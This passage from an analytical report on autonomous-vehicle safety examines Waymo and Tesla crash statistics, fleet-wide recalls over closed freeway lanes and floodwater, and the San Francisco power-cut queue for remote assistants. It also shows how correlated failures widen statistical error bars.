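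- Labels. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator, while Cruise entered "remote". An assessor who selects only "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other.
- Empty cars. Somebody was hurt in 44% of the driverless crashes in Jang's severity comparison when the car had people in it, but in only 14% when it was empty. If a fleet drives more empty cars at some hours, its injury rate will look better at those hours even if its driving is no better.

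### Testing by city

Anyone can run the test on Waymo's figures for each city, with the city as the condition. Phoenix is a natural reference because the fleet has driven most there. The figures imply about 52 injury crashes in 92.1 million miles in Phoenix and about 58 in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, the city with the highest rate. The rate in Los Angeles is 1.5 times the rate in Phoenix, with an interval of 1.05 to 2.2.

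That result is not good evidence that the fleet's failures concentrate in Los Angeles. Los Angeles has the highest ratio of the four cities compared with Phoenix, and an interval widened to account for four comparisons runs from 0.95 to 2.5, which includes 1. Human drivers also crash more in Los Angeles than in Phoenix, with a ratio of about 1.3. The fleet's ratio is only 1.2 times the human one, and the interval for that figure, about 0.8 to 1.7, also includes 1.

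Crash rates by city are harder to trust when the mileage is estimated. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, and divides an estimated 116 million miles among the cities by their shares of Waymo's cumulative driverless miles. This gives 10.2 crashes per million miles in Austin and 2.9 in Phoenix, a ratio of 3.5. But Waymo's cumulative mileage in Austin roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, so Austin's share of past miles is far below its share of recent ones. The estimate gives Austin 7.3 million miles for the eleven months, whereas Waymo's totals imply about 10 million there between January and June 2026 alone. This undercount probably accounts for much of Austin's apparently higher crash rate.

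A city is in any case a very coarse condition, which mixes rain with sun and wide avenues with narrow streets.

### What Waymo's crash types show

Waymo also sorts its injury crashes by type. Waymo sets the fleet's count for each type beside the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo fleet | Difference | Share of human crashes | Share of fleet crashes |
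|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | 41% | 9% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% | 17% | 53% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | 9% | 4% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | 7% | 1% |
| Lateral | 68 | 12 | −82% | 7% | 7% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | 7% | 5% |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% | 6% | 14% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% | 4% | 5% |
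| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% | 2% | 2% |

The fleet's rows add up to 167 crashes, about 16 short of its total. Waymo includes a row for head-on crashes in its airbag figures but not here, so the missing crashes may be head-on. Counting them would lower the front-to-rear share from 53% to 48%.

Chance cannot explain the gap between the two largest rows. If we treat the expected numbers as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is 94% to 98% for intersection crashes and 36% to 58% for front-to-rear crashes. The intersection result is also stable, since *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* found the same 96% reduction at 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%. That paper found no crash type in which the fleet was significantly worse than human drivers.

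Front-to-rear crashes make up three times as large a share of the fleet's crashes as of human drivers' crashes. The fleet still has about half as many of them per mile, but its rates for other crash types are further below the human rates. Jang's study covers all operators and uses no mileage, so it measures only shares. Single-vehicle crashes made up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. These results agree in direction with Waymo's table, but on their own they are compatible with any overall crash rate.

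Comparing crash types does not test whether failures concentrate in particular driving conditions. The crash rate for a condition is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven in that condition. A crash type has no miles of its own because it describes how the vehicles collided, so Waymo divides every type by all of the fleet's miles. Crash types also don't correspond to driving conditions. When a driver runs into the back of a car waiting at a red light, the crash happens at an intersection but counts as front-to-rear. The 96% reduction therefore applies to one kind of collision and does not measure how safely the cars handle intersections.

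### Hitting and being hit

The likely cause of a front-to-rear crash depends on which vehicle was in front. A car that runs into the one ahead was probably following too closely or braked too late. When another driver runs into the back of a Waymo car, that driver may be to blame, or the Waymo car may have stopped where other drivers wouldn't expect it to.

Jang measured the difference with quasi-induced exposure, which treats the vehicles that get hit as a rough sample of the traffic on the road. The number of times a group of vehicles hits others, divided by the number of times it gets hit, then measures how prone that group is to hitting others. The ratio is 1 for human drivers, because each rear-end crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, it was 0.121 (interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning that other drivers ran into them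 about eight times for every time they ran into someone.

If that ratio holds for Waymo's crashes, the Waymo car was hit from behind in about 78 of the 88 front-to-rear crashes in the table and hit the other vehicle in about 10. Human drivers would be expected to have about 85 of each. The fleet would then run into other vehicles almost 90% less often than people do but be hit from behind nearly as often, and the table's 48% reduction averages the two. These figures are approximate because Jang's ratio covers several operators and its data end in 2024.

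The method assumes that the vehicles that get hit are a fair sample of traffic. If driverless cars get hit more often because they brake abruptly, that assumption fails, and the ratio makes them look less prone to hitting others than they are. Jang looked for this bias by checking how often the vehicles were stationary at impact. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the driverless cars were stationary, compared with 65% of human-driven vehicles, so there was no sign of the bias. This is only mildly reassuring, because a car can brake sharply and still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it.

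In a proper concentration test, the condition would be hard braking with another vehicle close behind, and the test would require counting how often the fleet does it. Waymo's sensors record both the braking and the vehicle behind, so the company could publish the count.

### Dusk, rain and turning

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024, *Nature Communications*) found that accidents at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as likely for automated vehicles as for human drivers, and accidents while turning were 1.98 times as likely. Accidents in rain were about a third as likely (0.335 times) for automated vehicles.

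Abdel-Aty and Ding had data on 2,100 accidents of automated vehicles and about 35,000 of human drivers. For the main analysis, they took 548 accidents in California involving vehicles with automated driving systems and matched each with five accidents of human drivers. The six accidents in each group happened at the same location or a similar one nearby, on the same type of road, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day. They then used a regression to find which features distinguished the automated vehicle's accident from its five matches.

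The design compares accidents with accidents, so what it produces is an odds ratio. For dusk, that is the fleet's accidents at dusk divided by its accidents at other times, all divided by the same fraction for human drivers. Since accidents equal rate times miles, it works out as

odds ratio = (fleet rate ratio ÷ human rate ratio) × (fleet's dusk miles ÷ its other miles) ÷ (human dusk miles ÷ human other miles)

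The assessor wants the first bracket. The odds ratio equals it only if the fleet and human drivers did the same share of their driving at dusk. Matching by place and time should bring those shares closer, but it can't guarantee they are equal. For instance, test fleets that mostly stayed parked in the rain would have a low odds ratio for rain however well they drove. Abdel-Aty and Ding say in their supplement that direct comparison of the two groups is "still not viable" because exposure is so unbalanced.

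The result for dusk is fragile for other reasons too. According to the supplement, 2.55% of the 548 accidents, or 14, happened at dawn or dusk. The share in the full human sample was higher, at 4.89%, so the comparison points the other way before matching and adjustment. Matching also makes dusk hard to study, because at a given place and hour it is dusk only in certain weeks of the year. The published interval, 2.55 to 10.79, reflects the small sample but not these problems. The result for turning also depends on matching and adjustment, since the raw shares were nearly equal, at 10.8% and 10.5%.

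The data also mix different kinds of driving. Many of the cars were test vehicles with a person at the wheel who could take over. In 72% of the crashes where a vehicle with an automated driving system rear-ended a human-driven one, a person was driving the vehicle with the automated system. Abdel-Aty and Ding list as a limitation that it is difficult to know which system was active. Jang used only driverless crashes and found that one kind of turning crash was underrepresented, but does not consider this result directly comparable with Abdel-Aty and Ding's.

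The study was a reasonable first attempt given the data available at the time, and it identified conditions worth testing. It does not establish that today's driverless cars perform poorly at dusk or well in rain.

Later work has not settled either point. The studies from 2025 and 2026 discussed here count crashes by light, weather and road type without the miles driven in each. Waymo's own study by hour of day comes closest, because it used hourly traffic counts for human drivers. The same approach would work for light, because the time of sunset is known for every place and date and Waymo knows where each of its cars was. Weather records could supply the hours of rain, but somebody would still need to estimate how much less people drive when it's wet.

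### Tesla's supervised system in poor visibility

The most detailed public evidence on poor visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is not driverless. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The system relies on cameras alone. Its degradation detection software is supposed to alert the driver when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras.

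CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after a Tesla with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian, and that the investigation began with four crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall, covering 3,203,754 vehicles. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reported that there were nine crashes by then. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect the impaired visibility, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before the crash. Tesla had updated the software after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

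In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. One request concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "radar saves us", according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Electrek. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the case as an engineering analysis.

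The nine crashes do not show that the system's crashes concentrate in poor visibility. NHTSA picked them because visibility was poor, and there is no public figure for how many miles Teslas drive in glare or fog with the system on. But NHTSA is looking for a defect, and it can find one without knowing how often it occurs. Nine crashes in which the cameras lose sight of the road and the software doesn't detect this in time are good evidence of a specific weakness.

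Supervision makes it hard to turn such evidence into a failure rate for driverless cars. A supervised car crashes when the software fails and the driver doesn't catch the failure. Suppose the software fails ten times as often in fog as in clear air, but drivers are more alert in fog and catch 95% of failures there, compared with 80% in clear air. Crashes would then be only 10 × 5/20 = 2.5 times as common in fog. Low sun could instead exaggerate the difference, because it can dazzle the driver as well as the cameras. Long stretches of smooth driving also make people less watchful, so some crashes reflect inattention as much as software.

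Evidence from a supervised system can therefore show that a weakness exists and how it works, but not how often a driverless car would crash for the same reason, because a driverless car has nobody to alert and must slow down or stop by itself. The evidence applies most closely to Tesla's own driverless cars, to the extent that they use the same cameras and software, and much less to Waymo's, which also have radar and lidar.

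### How far concentration is established

| Fleet | Condition | Is concentration established? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | City | No. Los Angeles has the highest rate, but chance could explain the excess. |
| Waymo | Rain, fog, dusk, type of street | Untested. Crash reports exist, but not miles by condition. |
| Waymo | Closed freeway lanes | Likely, but unmeasured. |
| Tesla, supervised | Glare, fog, dust | A weakness is well supported. Its rate is unknown. |
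| Tesla, driverless | Any | Untested. |
| Zoox, Apollo Go | Any | Untested. |

The evidence on Waymo's crashes establishes large differences between types of collision, but it does not establish that crashes concentrate in any driving condition. Such concentration could easily exist without showing up in the published data. If 1% of the fleet's miles had an injury-crash rate five times the average, those miles would account for only about 9 of its 183 injury crashes.

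Closed freeway lanes need a different test, because the failures there are mostly wrongful entries rather than crashes. A car can enter a closed lane only where a lane is closed, so a comparison with ordinary streets is pointless. The test has to compare the fleet's wrongful entries per closure with those of human drivers, and neither figure is public. One fleet's repeated entries were serious enough for a recall and a freeway ban, so its rate is likely well above the human one, since most drivers can tell when a row of cones has closed a lane.

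## How to trace failures in many vehicles to a shared cause

When several cars in a fleet make the same mistake, an assessor has to find out what they had in common, because the repair depends on it. There are three main possibilities:

- Common condition: the same software meets the same difficult situation, such as a lane closure that it misreads.
- Shared resource: something that many cars rely on, such as remote assistance or the mobile network, becomes overloaded or stops working.
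- Common release: a software update or map change carries an error to every car that receives it.

An operator's incident log should record the time, place and software version of each failure. The three causes leave different patterns in it:

| Cause | Time | Place | Software version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common condition | In a burst during a storm or a closure, or singly over years | Wherever the condition exists, in any city | Every version with the weak logic, often several in a row |
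| Shared resource | Many cars within minutes, until the resource recovers | Everywhere the resource serves, including roads with no difficulty of their own | Makes no difference |
| Common release | From soon after the release until its withdrawal | Anywhere for a software error, one spot for a map error | Only the new version |

### Sorting the incidents

1. Set aside deliberate stops. When an operator suspends its service, cars pull over all across a city, and the log can look like a mass failure.
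2. Group the incidents by what the car did wrong. "Drove between cones" and "missed a ramp sign" may have different causes, even if both cars ended up in the same roadworks.
3. Compare software versions at the same place and time. If an operator introduces a release in stages, the cars still on the old version serve as a control group.
4. Compare places. Cars on one version should fail where the condition is present and cope where it is absent.
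5. Check what each stopped car was waiting for. If most of them had an unanswered request to remote assistance, the staff were probably overloaded.
6. Replay the incident. The operator can run the recorded sensor data through the software again with one thing changed, such as a closure added to the map. If the car now behaves correctly, that is good evidence of the cause.

For the third step, suppose that cars running a new software version drive 60% of a fleet's miles and have all 12 failures of some type. If the version made no difference, the chance of this would be 0.6¹², or about 0.2%. But this calculation assumes the failures are independent. If all 12 happened at one road closure that only updated cars passed, they are very weak evidence that the version made a difference.

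Outsiders can do only part of this tracing. The crash reports that NHTSA publishes include the software version, so outsiders can compare versions. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a third-party copy of one report, lists a Waymo car on Version 10 of the company's fifth-generation system. Another copy from Platform Aeronaut, also of a report filed in May 2026, lists Version 11. But in a report on a crash in Austin, also copied by Platform Aeronaut, the street names and the day of the month are withheld. Without the day, outsiders can't tell whether two crashes happened on the same evening. Recall filings are more useful for failures that end without a crash, because the manufacturer has to describe the defect and give a chronology.

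### One weakness, many cars

Two Waymo crashes in Phoenix in December 2023 are a clear example of a common condition. One car struck a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle, and then a second car struck the same pickup. According to Tech Brew (2024), Waymo found that its software had made the same wrong prediction in both cars about how the pickup would move.

A shared weakness can cause failures that are spread over years. In 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars over collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* reports 16 such collisions from 2022 to 2024. Someone who searched the log only for bursts of failures would have missed them.

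### Closed freeway lanes

The best-documented case is that of Waymo vehicles driving into freeway roadworks. The main source for the spring 2026 incidents is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in June and amended on 2 July. The recall covers all 3,871 Waymo vehicles able to drive on freeways without a human driver, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect.

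The first six entries record events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo's Field Safety Committee started reviewing these events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a similar trip in May. He remembered construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". The police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

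Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" not recognising the roadworks. These are different errors, because a car with the wrong priorities may still have detected the cones correctly. For instance, its planning software might have rated braking hard in fast traffic as more dangerous than driving through a gap between two cones. Waymo did not specify which hazards the cars were avoiding, and the "and/or" leaves open how many of the seven cars made each error.

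Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the cars on 16 June, resumed freeway driving from 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. In the original filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised little more than software improvements and extra operating procedures. In the July amendment, Waymo said the new software was better at recognising freeway roadworks, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside them. Waymo also said it had changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and to let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered one.

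AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the new filing (26E086), counts eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. A Reuters report that Boursorama carried in French gives the same totals and adds that the last three came three days after Waymo changed the approved operating domain to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collision or injury in these eleven entries, and its filing on the spring entries mentions none.

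The eight probably include the three cars that entered roadworks on Route 101 on 5 November (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The dates fit, but the published summaries do not confirm it. The autumn recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was still working on a repair in late November and had taken its cars off freeways in every city, not only in California, where the regulator had barred them.

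In the sorting table, these entries best fit a common condition. They happened in two metropolitan areas, in bursts weeks or months apart, and both before and after the June software. A single bad release would have stopped causing entries once Waymo replaced it. This pattern doesn't prove that one fault explains all 24, because the June software may have fixed the old fault but failed for a new reason.

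The Phoenix entries may have a second cause. Those closures were planned, so a map that included them could have kept the cars away even if the software could not read the signs. If the closures were missing from the map, every car in Phoenix lacked the same information.

### What 13 entries on three dates prove

The 13 spring entries that Waymo dated fall on only three days. Suppose they had been independent and equally likely on each of the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. There are 8,436 ways to choose three days out of 38, and the chance that all 13 entries land on a given three is (3/38)¹³. The chance that they land on any three days or fewer is therefore at most

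8,436 × (3/38)¹³ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹

or about four in a hundred billion. So the entries did not arrive like independent events at a steady rate, which is the assumption behind the Poisson intervals on Waymo's crash rates.

That is a fairly weak conclusion, because roadworks don't arrive at a steady rate either. The dates leave several things open:

- How often the software failed. If seven cars met the closure on 18 May and all seven drove in, the software fails there almost every time. If 700 met it, the failure rate was 1%. The filing has no count of the cars that handled the closures correctly.
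- How much the roadworks contributed. Badly placed cones mislead human drivers too, and their mistakes would also fall on the same night. An assessor would want to know how many human drivers entered the same lanes.
- Whether each date involved one closure or several. The filing describes the five cars of 19 April as entering construction "zones", without locations.
- How complete the list is. The committee considered "these and other events". If it paid most attention to dates with several entries, the list exaggerates the clustering.

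The dates alone therefore can't establish that the software was at fault. Waymo's own finding is substantial further evidence, because the company has the full logs and no obvious reason to blame its software wrongly. Together, the dates and the finding make a strong case that the failures were correlated because they shared a software cause. We don't know how strong the correlation was among cars that had reached a closure. In estimating how often such episodes occur, the 13 entries count as closer to three observations than to 13.

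### Floodwater

A single incident can reveal a shared weakness. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, during extreme weather. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reported that the flood swept the car away.

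The sensing had worked, but the software slowed the car where it should have stopped. A dirty lens or loose cable on one car can't explain that error, and Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles, across both the fifth and sixth generations. A single incident can't show a cluster in time or place, so the case for a shared cause rested entirely on understanding how the failure happened.

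Waymo narrowed the operating domain on the day of the incident. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This interim measure did not change the decision logic. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and the agency told it to file an amended report describing the remedy.

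An operator can keep its cars away from water only if it knows where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This suggests that the April restrictions did not keep every car out of floods. However, they applied only to higher-speed roads, and the May incidents may have happened on slower ones.

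In November 2026, floods in San Francisco reached three feet in places, and several Waymo cars stalled in traffic. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), relaying the local site SFist, mentions two flooded lanes on Oak Street. If the cars stopped because they had detected the water, they did what the San Antonio car should have done. Stopping together would still be a shared failure of another kind, because a row of stationary cars blocks other traffic during an emergency.

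Another recall followed a single event. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at the hand signal of an officer directing traffic. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. AutoSpies reported that this recall, too, covered the whole fleet of 4,488. Any of those cars could have lost sight of an officer in the same way.

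### Fog, rain and snow

Having several types of sensor protects a car well against a fault in one of them, but less well against weather. In *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, Jacobs describes how Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar and check the readings against stored maps. Darkness hampers a camera but not a lidar, which supplies its own light. Low sun can dazzle a camera without affecting radar. But fog weakens both cameras and lidar.

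Cameras collect visible light, with wavelengths of about 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres, and automotive lidars mostly use near-infrared light, at about 0.9 or 1.5 micrometres. Fog droplets are typically larger than these wavelengths, at several micrometres across or more, so they scatter both kinds of light to a similar degree.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. If visibility is *V*, the fraction of light that survives a distance *d* is

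0.05^(*d*/*V*)

In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, 5% of light survives a 100-metre trip. If a pedestrian is 50 metres away, 0.05^0.5, or 22%, of the light travelling from the pedestrian reaches the camera. The camera also picks up stray light scattered by the fog, which reduces contrast. A lidar pulse has to travel out and back, 100 metres in all, so only 5% of its light survives. The lidar therefore loses more light than the camera does, just when the car needs a backup for the camera.

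Rain and snow affect the two sensors in similar ways. Drops on a sensor's window bend incoming light, and slush can cover several windows at once. Falling snowflakes reflect laser pulses and can look like small objects close to the car. Snow on the ground hides lane markings from both sensors.

Radar works much better in fog because its waves are about four millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, and pass through almost unaffected. Heavy rain weakens them somewhat, because large raindrops are closer to that size. But radar gives a coarser picture than lidar or a camera. It will usually detect a lorry ahead, but it is poor at detecting a row of plastic cones. A car in fog may therefore still be able to avoid a large vehicle but fail to recognise a closed lane.

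An assessor should not accept a claim that two sensors fail independently if the evidence comes only from clear weather. Fog can disable both, and it can cover a whole district, so many cars lose the same two sensors in the same hour. In the log, these failures would coincide with fog and affect every software version, much like a logic error that appears only in fog. Replaying the sensor data can tell the two causes apart. If a pedestrian the car missed is also missing from the recordings, the sensors failed, but if the pedestrian is there, the software failed.

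### The San Francisco power cut

During the power cut of 20 December 2025, the cars faced a common condition, dark traffic signals, which they treat as four-way stops. They then overloaded a shared resource, the remote assistants who confirm some of the crossings.

Waymo said that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes the company's account that the outage "created a concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation, and that the slow answers added to the congestion. The confirmation procedure dated from early deployment. Such a check causes little delay when one signal is out, because only one or two cars request confirmation. But when a third of a city loses power, hundreds of cars reach dark signals and request confirmation within the same hour.

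Congestion probably made this worse. A car waiting for an answer in the middle of a junction creates an unusual scene for the cars behind it, which may then send their own requests. Jacobs describes video clips of several Waymo cars stopped at the same junction, with none going first. Identical cautious cars may each wait for another to move.

The delays affected the emergency services. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that Waymo's press office said at 4 pm that its cars were still serving the city. At 5:46 pm, the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended the service minutes later. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, adds that one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf, and seven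 more blocked a road at Alamo Square. All the blocked junctions evidently had to share a phone line too. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone to the company, on a day when calls to the emergency number rose by 40%.

People had to remove about 60 cars by hand. That is just under 4% of the 1,593 long stops, which is consistent with Waymo's statement that the car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of them.

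The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the software could handle a dark signal, but much weaker evidence that the fleet handled the power cut. The total may count a car as a success even if it blocked a junction for ten minutes before crossing. It also mixes the five quiet hours with the hour when the queue built up. Hourly figures for crossings, requests and waiting times would show how quickly the system deteriorated.

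Critics focused on how a larger emergency would affect a fleet. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, said that after a fleet responds badly to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to NHTSA, argued that remote staff are there for when the software does not respond as it should. She wants federal rules for remote operations, with backup staff for catastrophic failures.

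Backup staff would have helped in December, when the cars could still reach the assistants but had to wait. They would not help if an earthquake brought down the mobile network. The two failures would also look different in the log. Waiting times grow gradually when staff are overloaded, whereas a lost network cuts off every car in the area at once. Koopman's demand is the harder one to satisfy because the cars would have to clear junctions and make way for fire engines without any help.

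### A queue with too few staff

An example with invented figures shows why the service could run smoothly for hours and then deteriorate quickly. Suppose 20 remote assistants serve 800 cars, about as many as Waymo then had in the Bay Area. That is one assistant for every 40 cars, close to Waymo's worldwide ratio of one to 43 in February 2026. Each request takes an assistant one minute, so the assistants can answer 20 a minute.

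On an ordinary day, each car drives for 80 minutes between requests. The fleet sends about ten requests a minute, the assistants are busy half the time, and hardly any car has to wait.

Then the power fails, and each car needs help after every 20 minutes of driving. With all 800 cars moving, the fleet would send 40 requests a minute, twice what the assistants can answer. The queue grows by about 20 cars a minute at first, then more slowly because stopped cars send no new requests. About 250 cars are stopped after 20 minutes, and about 380 after an hour.

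The queue levels off at 400. Twenty answers a minute, shared among 800 cars, give each car one answer every 40 minutes. The car spends 20 of those minutes driving, so it spends the other 20 stopped. In general, when all the assistants are busy, the time a car stands still for each request is

*W* = *Nh*/*s* − *T*

where *N* is the number of cars, *h* the minutes an assistant needs for each request, *s* the number of assistants and *T* the minutes a car drives between requests.

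| Situation | Cars in service | Minutes driven between requests | Minutes per answer | Minutes stopped per request | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 800 | 80 | 1 | about 1 | about 10 |
| Power cut | 800 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 400 |
| Power cut, harder questions | 800 | 20 | 2 | 60 | 600 |
| Power cut, 300 cars withdrawn | 500 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 100 |

Doubling the ordinary load from ten requests a minute to nearly 20 would make little visible difference, but doubling it again stops half the fleet. A long record of quick answers on ordinary days is therefore almost no help in predicting what will happen when demand exceeds capacity. An operator should be able to state how many requests a minute the system can handle before that happens.

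The table also shows how much harm comes from slower answers. Jammed junctions are harder to assess on a video feed than clear ones, so answers are likely to take longer just when requests increase. Withdrawing cars early helps a lot, and so does having them ask less often. If the cars asked about only half as many crossings, the load would fall just below what 20 assistants can handle.

The example leaves out much that matters in practice. Assistants can answer urgent requests first, and a stopped car can trap others that haven't requested help. If one team serves several cities, a power cut in San Francisco could also delay a car in Phoenix, where every traffic signal is working. That delay would be the clearest evidence in the log that the cars share a resource, because nothing on the Phoenix road would explain it.

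On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Human drivers were stuck in the same jam, so the delay alone isn't evidence of a fault in the fleet. The flat batteries are more specific to the fleet, because cars that have been driving all evening may run low at about the same time, and they have no driver to decide to leave early. GSMinfo reports that the mayor's office now uses virtual boundaries to keep driverless cars away from large events. This removes the exposure but doesn't make the cars any better at coping with crowds.

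### Errors that arrive with a release

A faulty release is easier to identify than a weakness that was always there, because it has a start date. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo tied its school-bus defect to software from its 20 August 2025 release until its 5 November release. But a car with the faulty software drove normally until it met a stopped school bus. Such failures can seem to come from a situation the cars all met, rather than from the release, unless somebody compares the failure rate per school bus before and after the release.

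A map error causes failures only where the map is wrong. If a map marks a closed ramp as open, every car routed that way will try to use it, while the same software behaves correctly elsewhere. One car's wrong turn is weak evidence of a map error, so an assessor needs to check whether other cars with the same map made the same turn, and whether they stopped after the map was corrected and the software left unchanged.

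Operators can send repairs through the same channel that spreads an error. Waymo's flood restrictions reached all 3,791 affected vehicles on the day of the San Antonio incident. An operator can limit the damage from a bad update by testing it on a few cars first, but an urgent safety restriction usually has to reach every car at once. These restrictions need particular care, because if one contains a mistake, there are no cars without it left for comparison.

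The cause of Apollo Go's apparent shutdown in Wuhan in April 2026 is harder to identify. No single road condition could explain why cars all over a city stopped at once, but a lost connection, a failed server or a faulty update could. The log would make it possible to tell these causes apart, because an update would have stopped only the cars that had received it, whereas a failed server would have stopped every car that depended on it. Without that log, outsiders can't tell what happened. The cause matters to any operator because introducing updates in stages would protect against a repeat only if an update was to blame.

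## How to calculate what correlation does to risk

Correlation does not change the average number of failures. Suppose two cars each fail on 10% of nights. If they fail independently, both fail on 1% of nights and exactly one fails on 18%, so the expected number of failures per night is 2 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.18 = 0.2. If they always fail together, both fail on 10% of nights and neither fails on the rest, so the expected number is again 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

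Mathematicians call this rule linearity of expectation. If *Xᵢ* is the number of failures of car *i*, then

E[*X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X_N*] = E[*X*₁] + E[*X*₂] + … + E[*X_N*]

however strongly the cars' failures are correlated. Someone who proves that a fleet's failures are correlated has therefore not refuted a claim about its true average. But nobody observes the true average. An assessor has an estimate from a limited record, and correlation makes that estimate less certain. It also makes the worst day worse.

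### How much to widen the error bars

The uncertainty of a count depends on its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose *m* cars meet the same condition, such as one closed lane, and each either fails or copes. Let *σ*² be the variance of one car's result and *r* the correlation between any two cars' results, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always match. The variance of the number of failures is the sum of the *m* separate variances, plus a covariance of *rσ*² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of cars:

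variance = *mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*rσ*² = *mσ*² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

The part in square brackets is called the design effect, a term from survey statistics, where members of one household tend to give similar answers. When failures are rare, *r* is roughly the chance that a second car fails given that the first has failed. With 20 cars and *r* = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8.

An analyst can widen a Poisson interval by dividing the number of failures by the design effect, finding the interval for that smaller number, and multiplying both limits by the design effect. Suppose a fleet's cars meet lane closures 10,000 times, in 500 groups of 20, and wrongly enter the closed lane 48 times. The ordinary interval is 35 to 64 entries, or 0.35% to 0.64% of encounters. With a design effect of 4.8, the 48 entries count as 10 independent ones. The interval for 10 is 4.8 to 18.4, and multiplying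 both limits by 4.8 gives 23 to 88 entries, or 0.23% to 0.88% of encounters.

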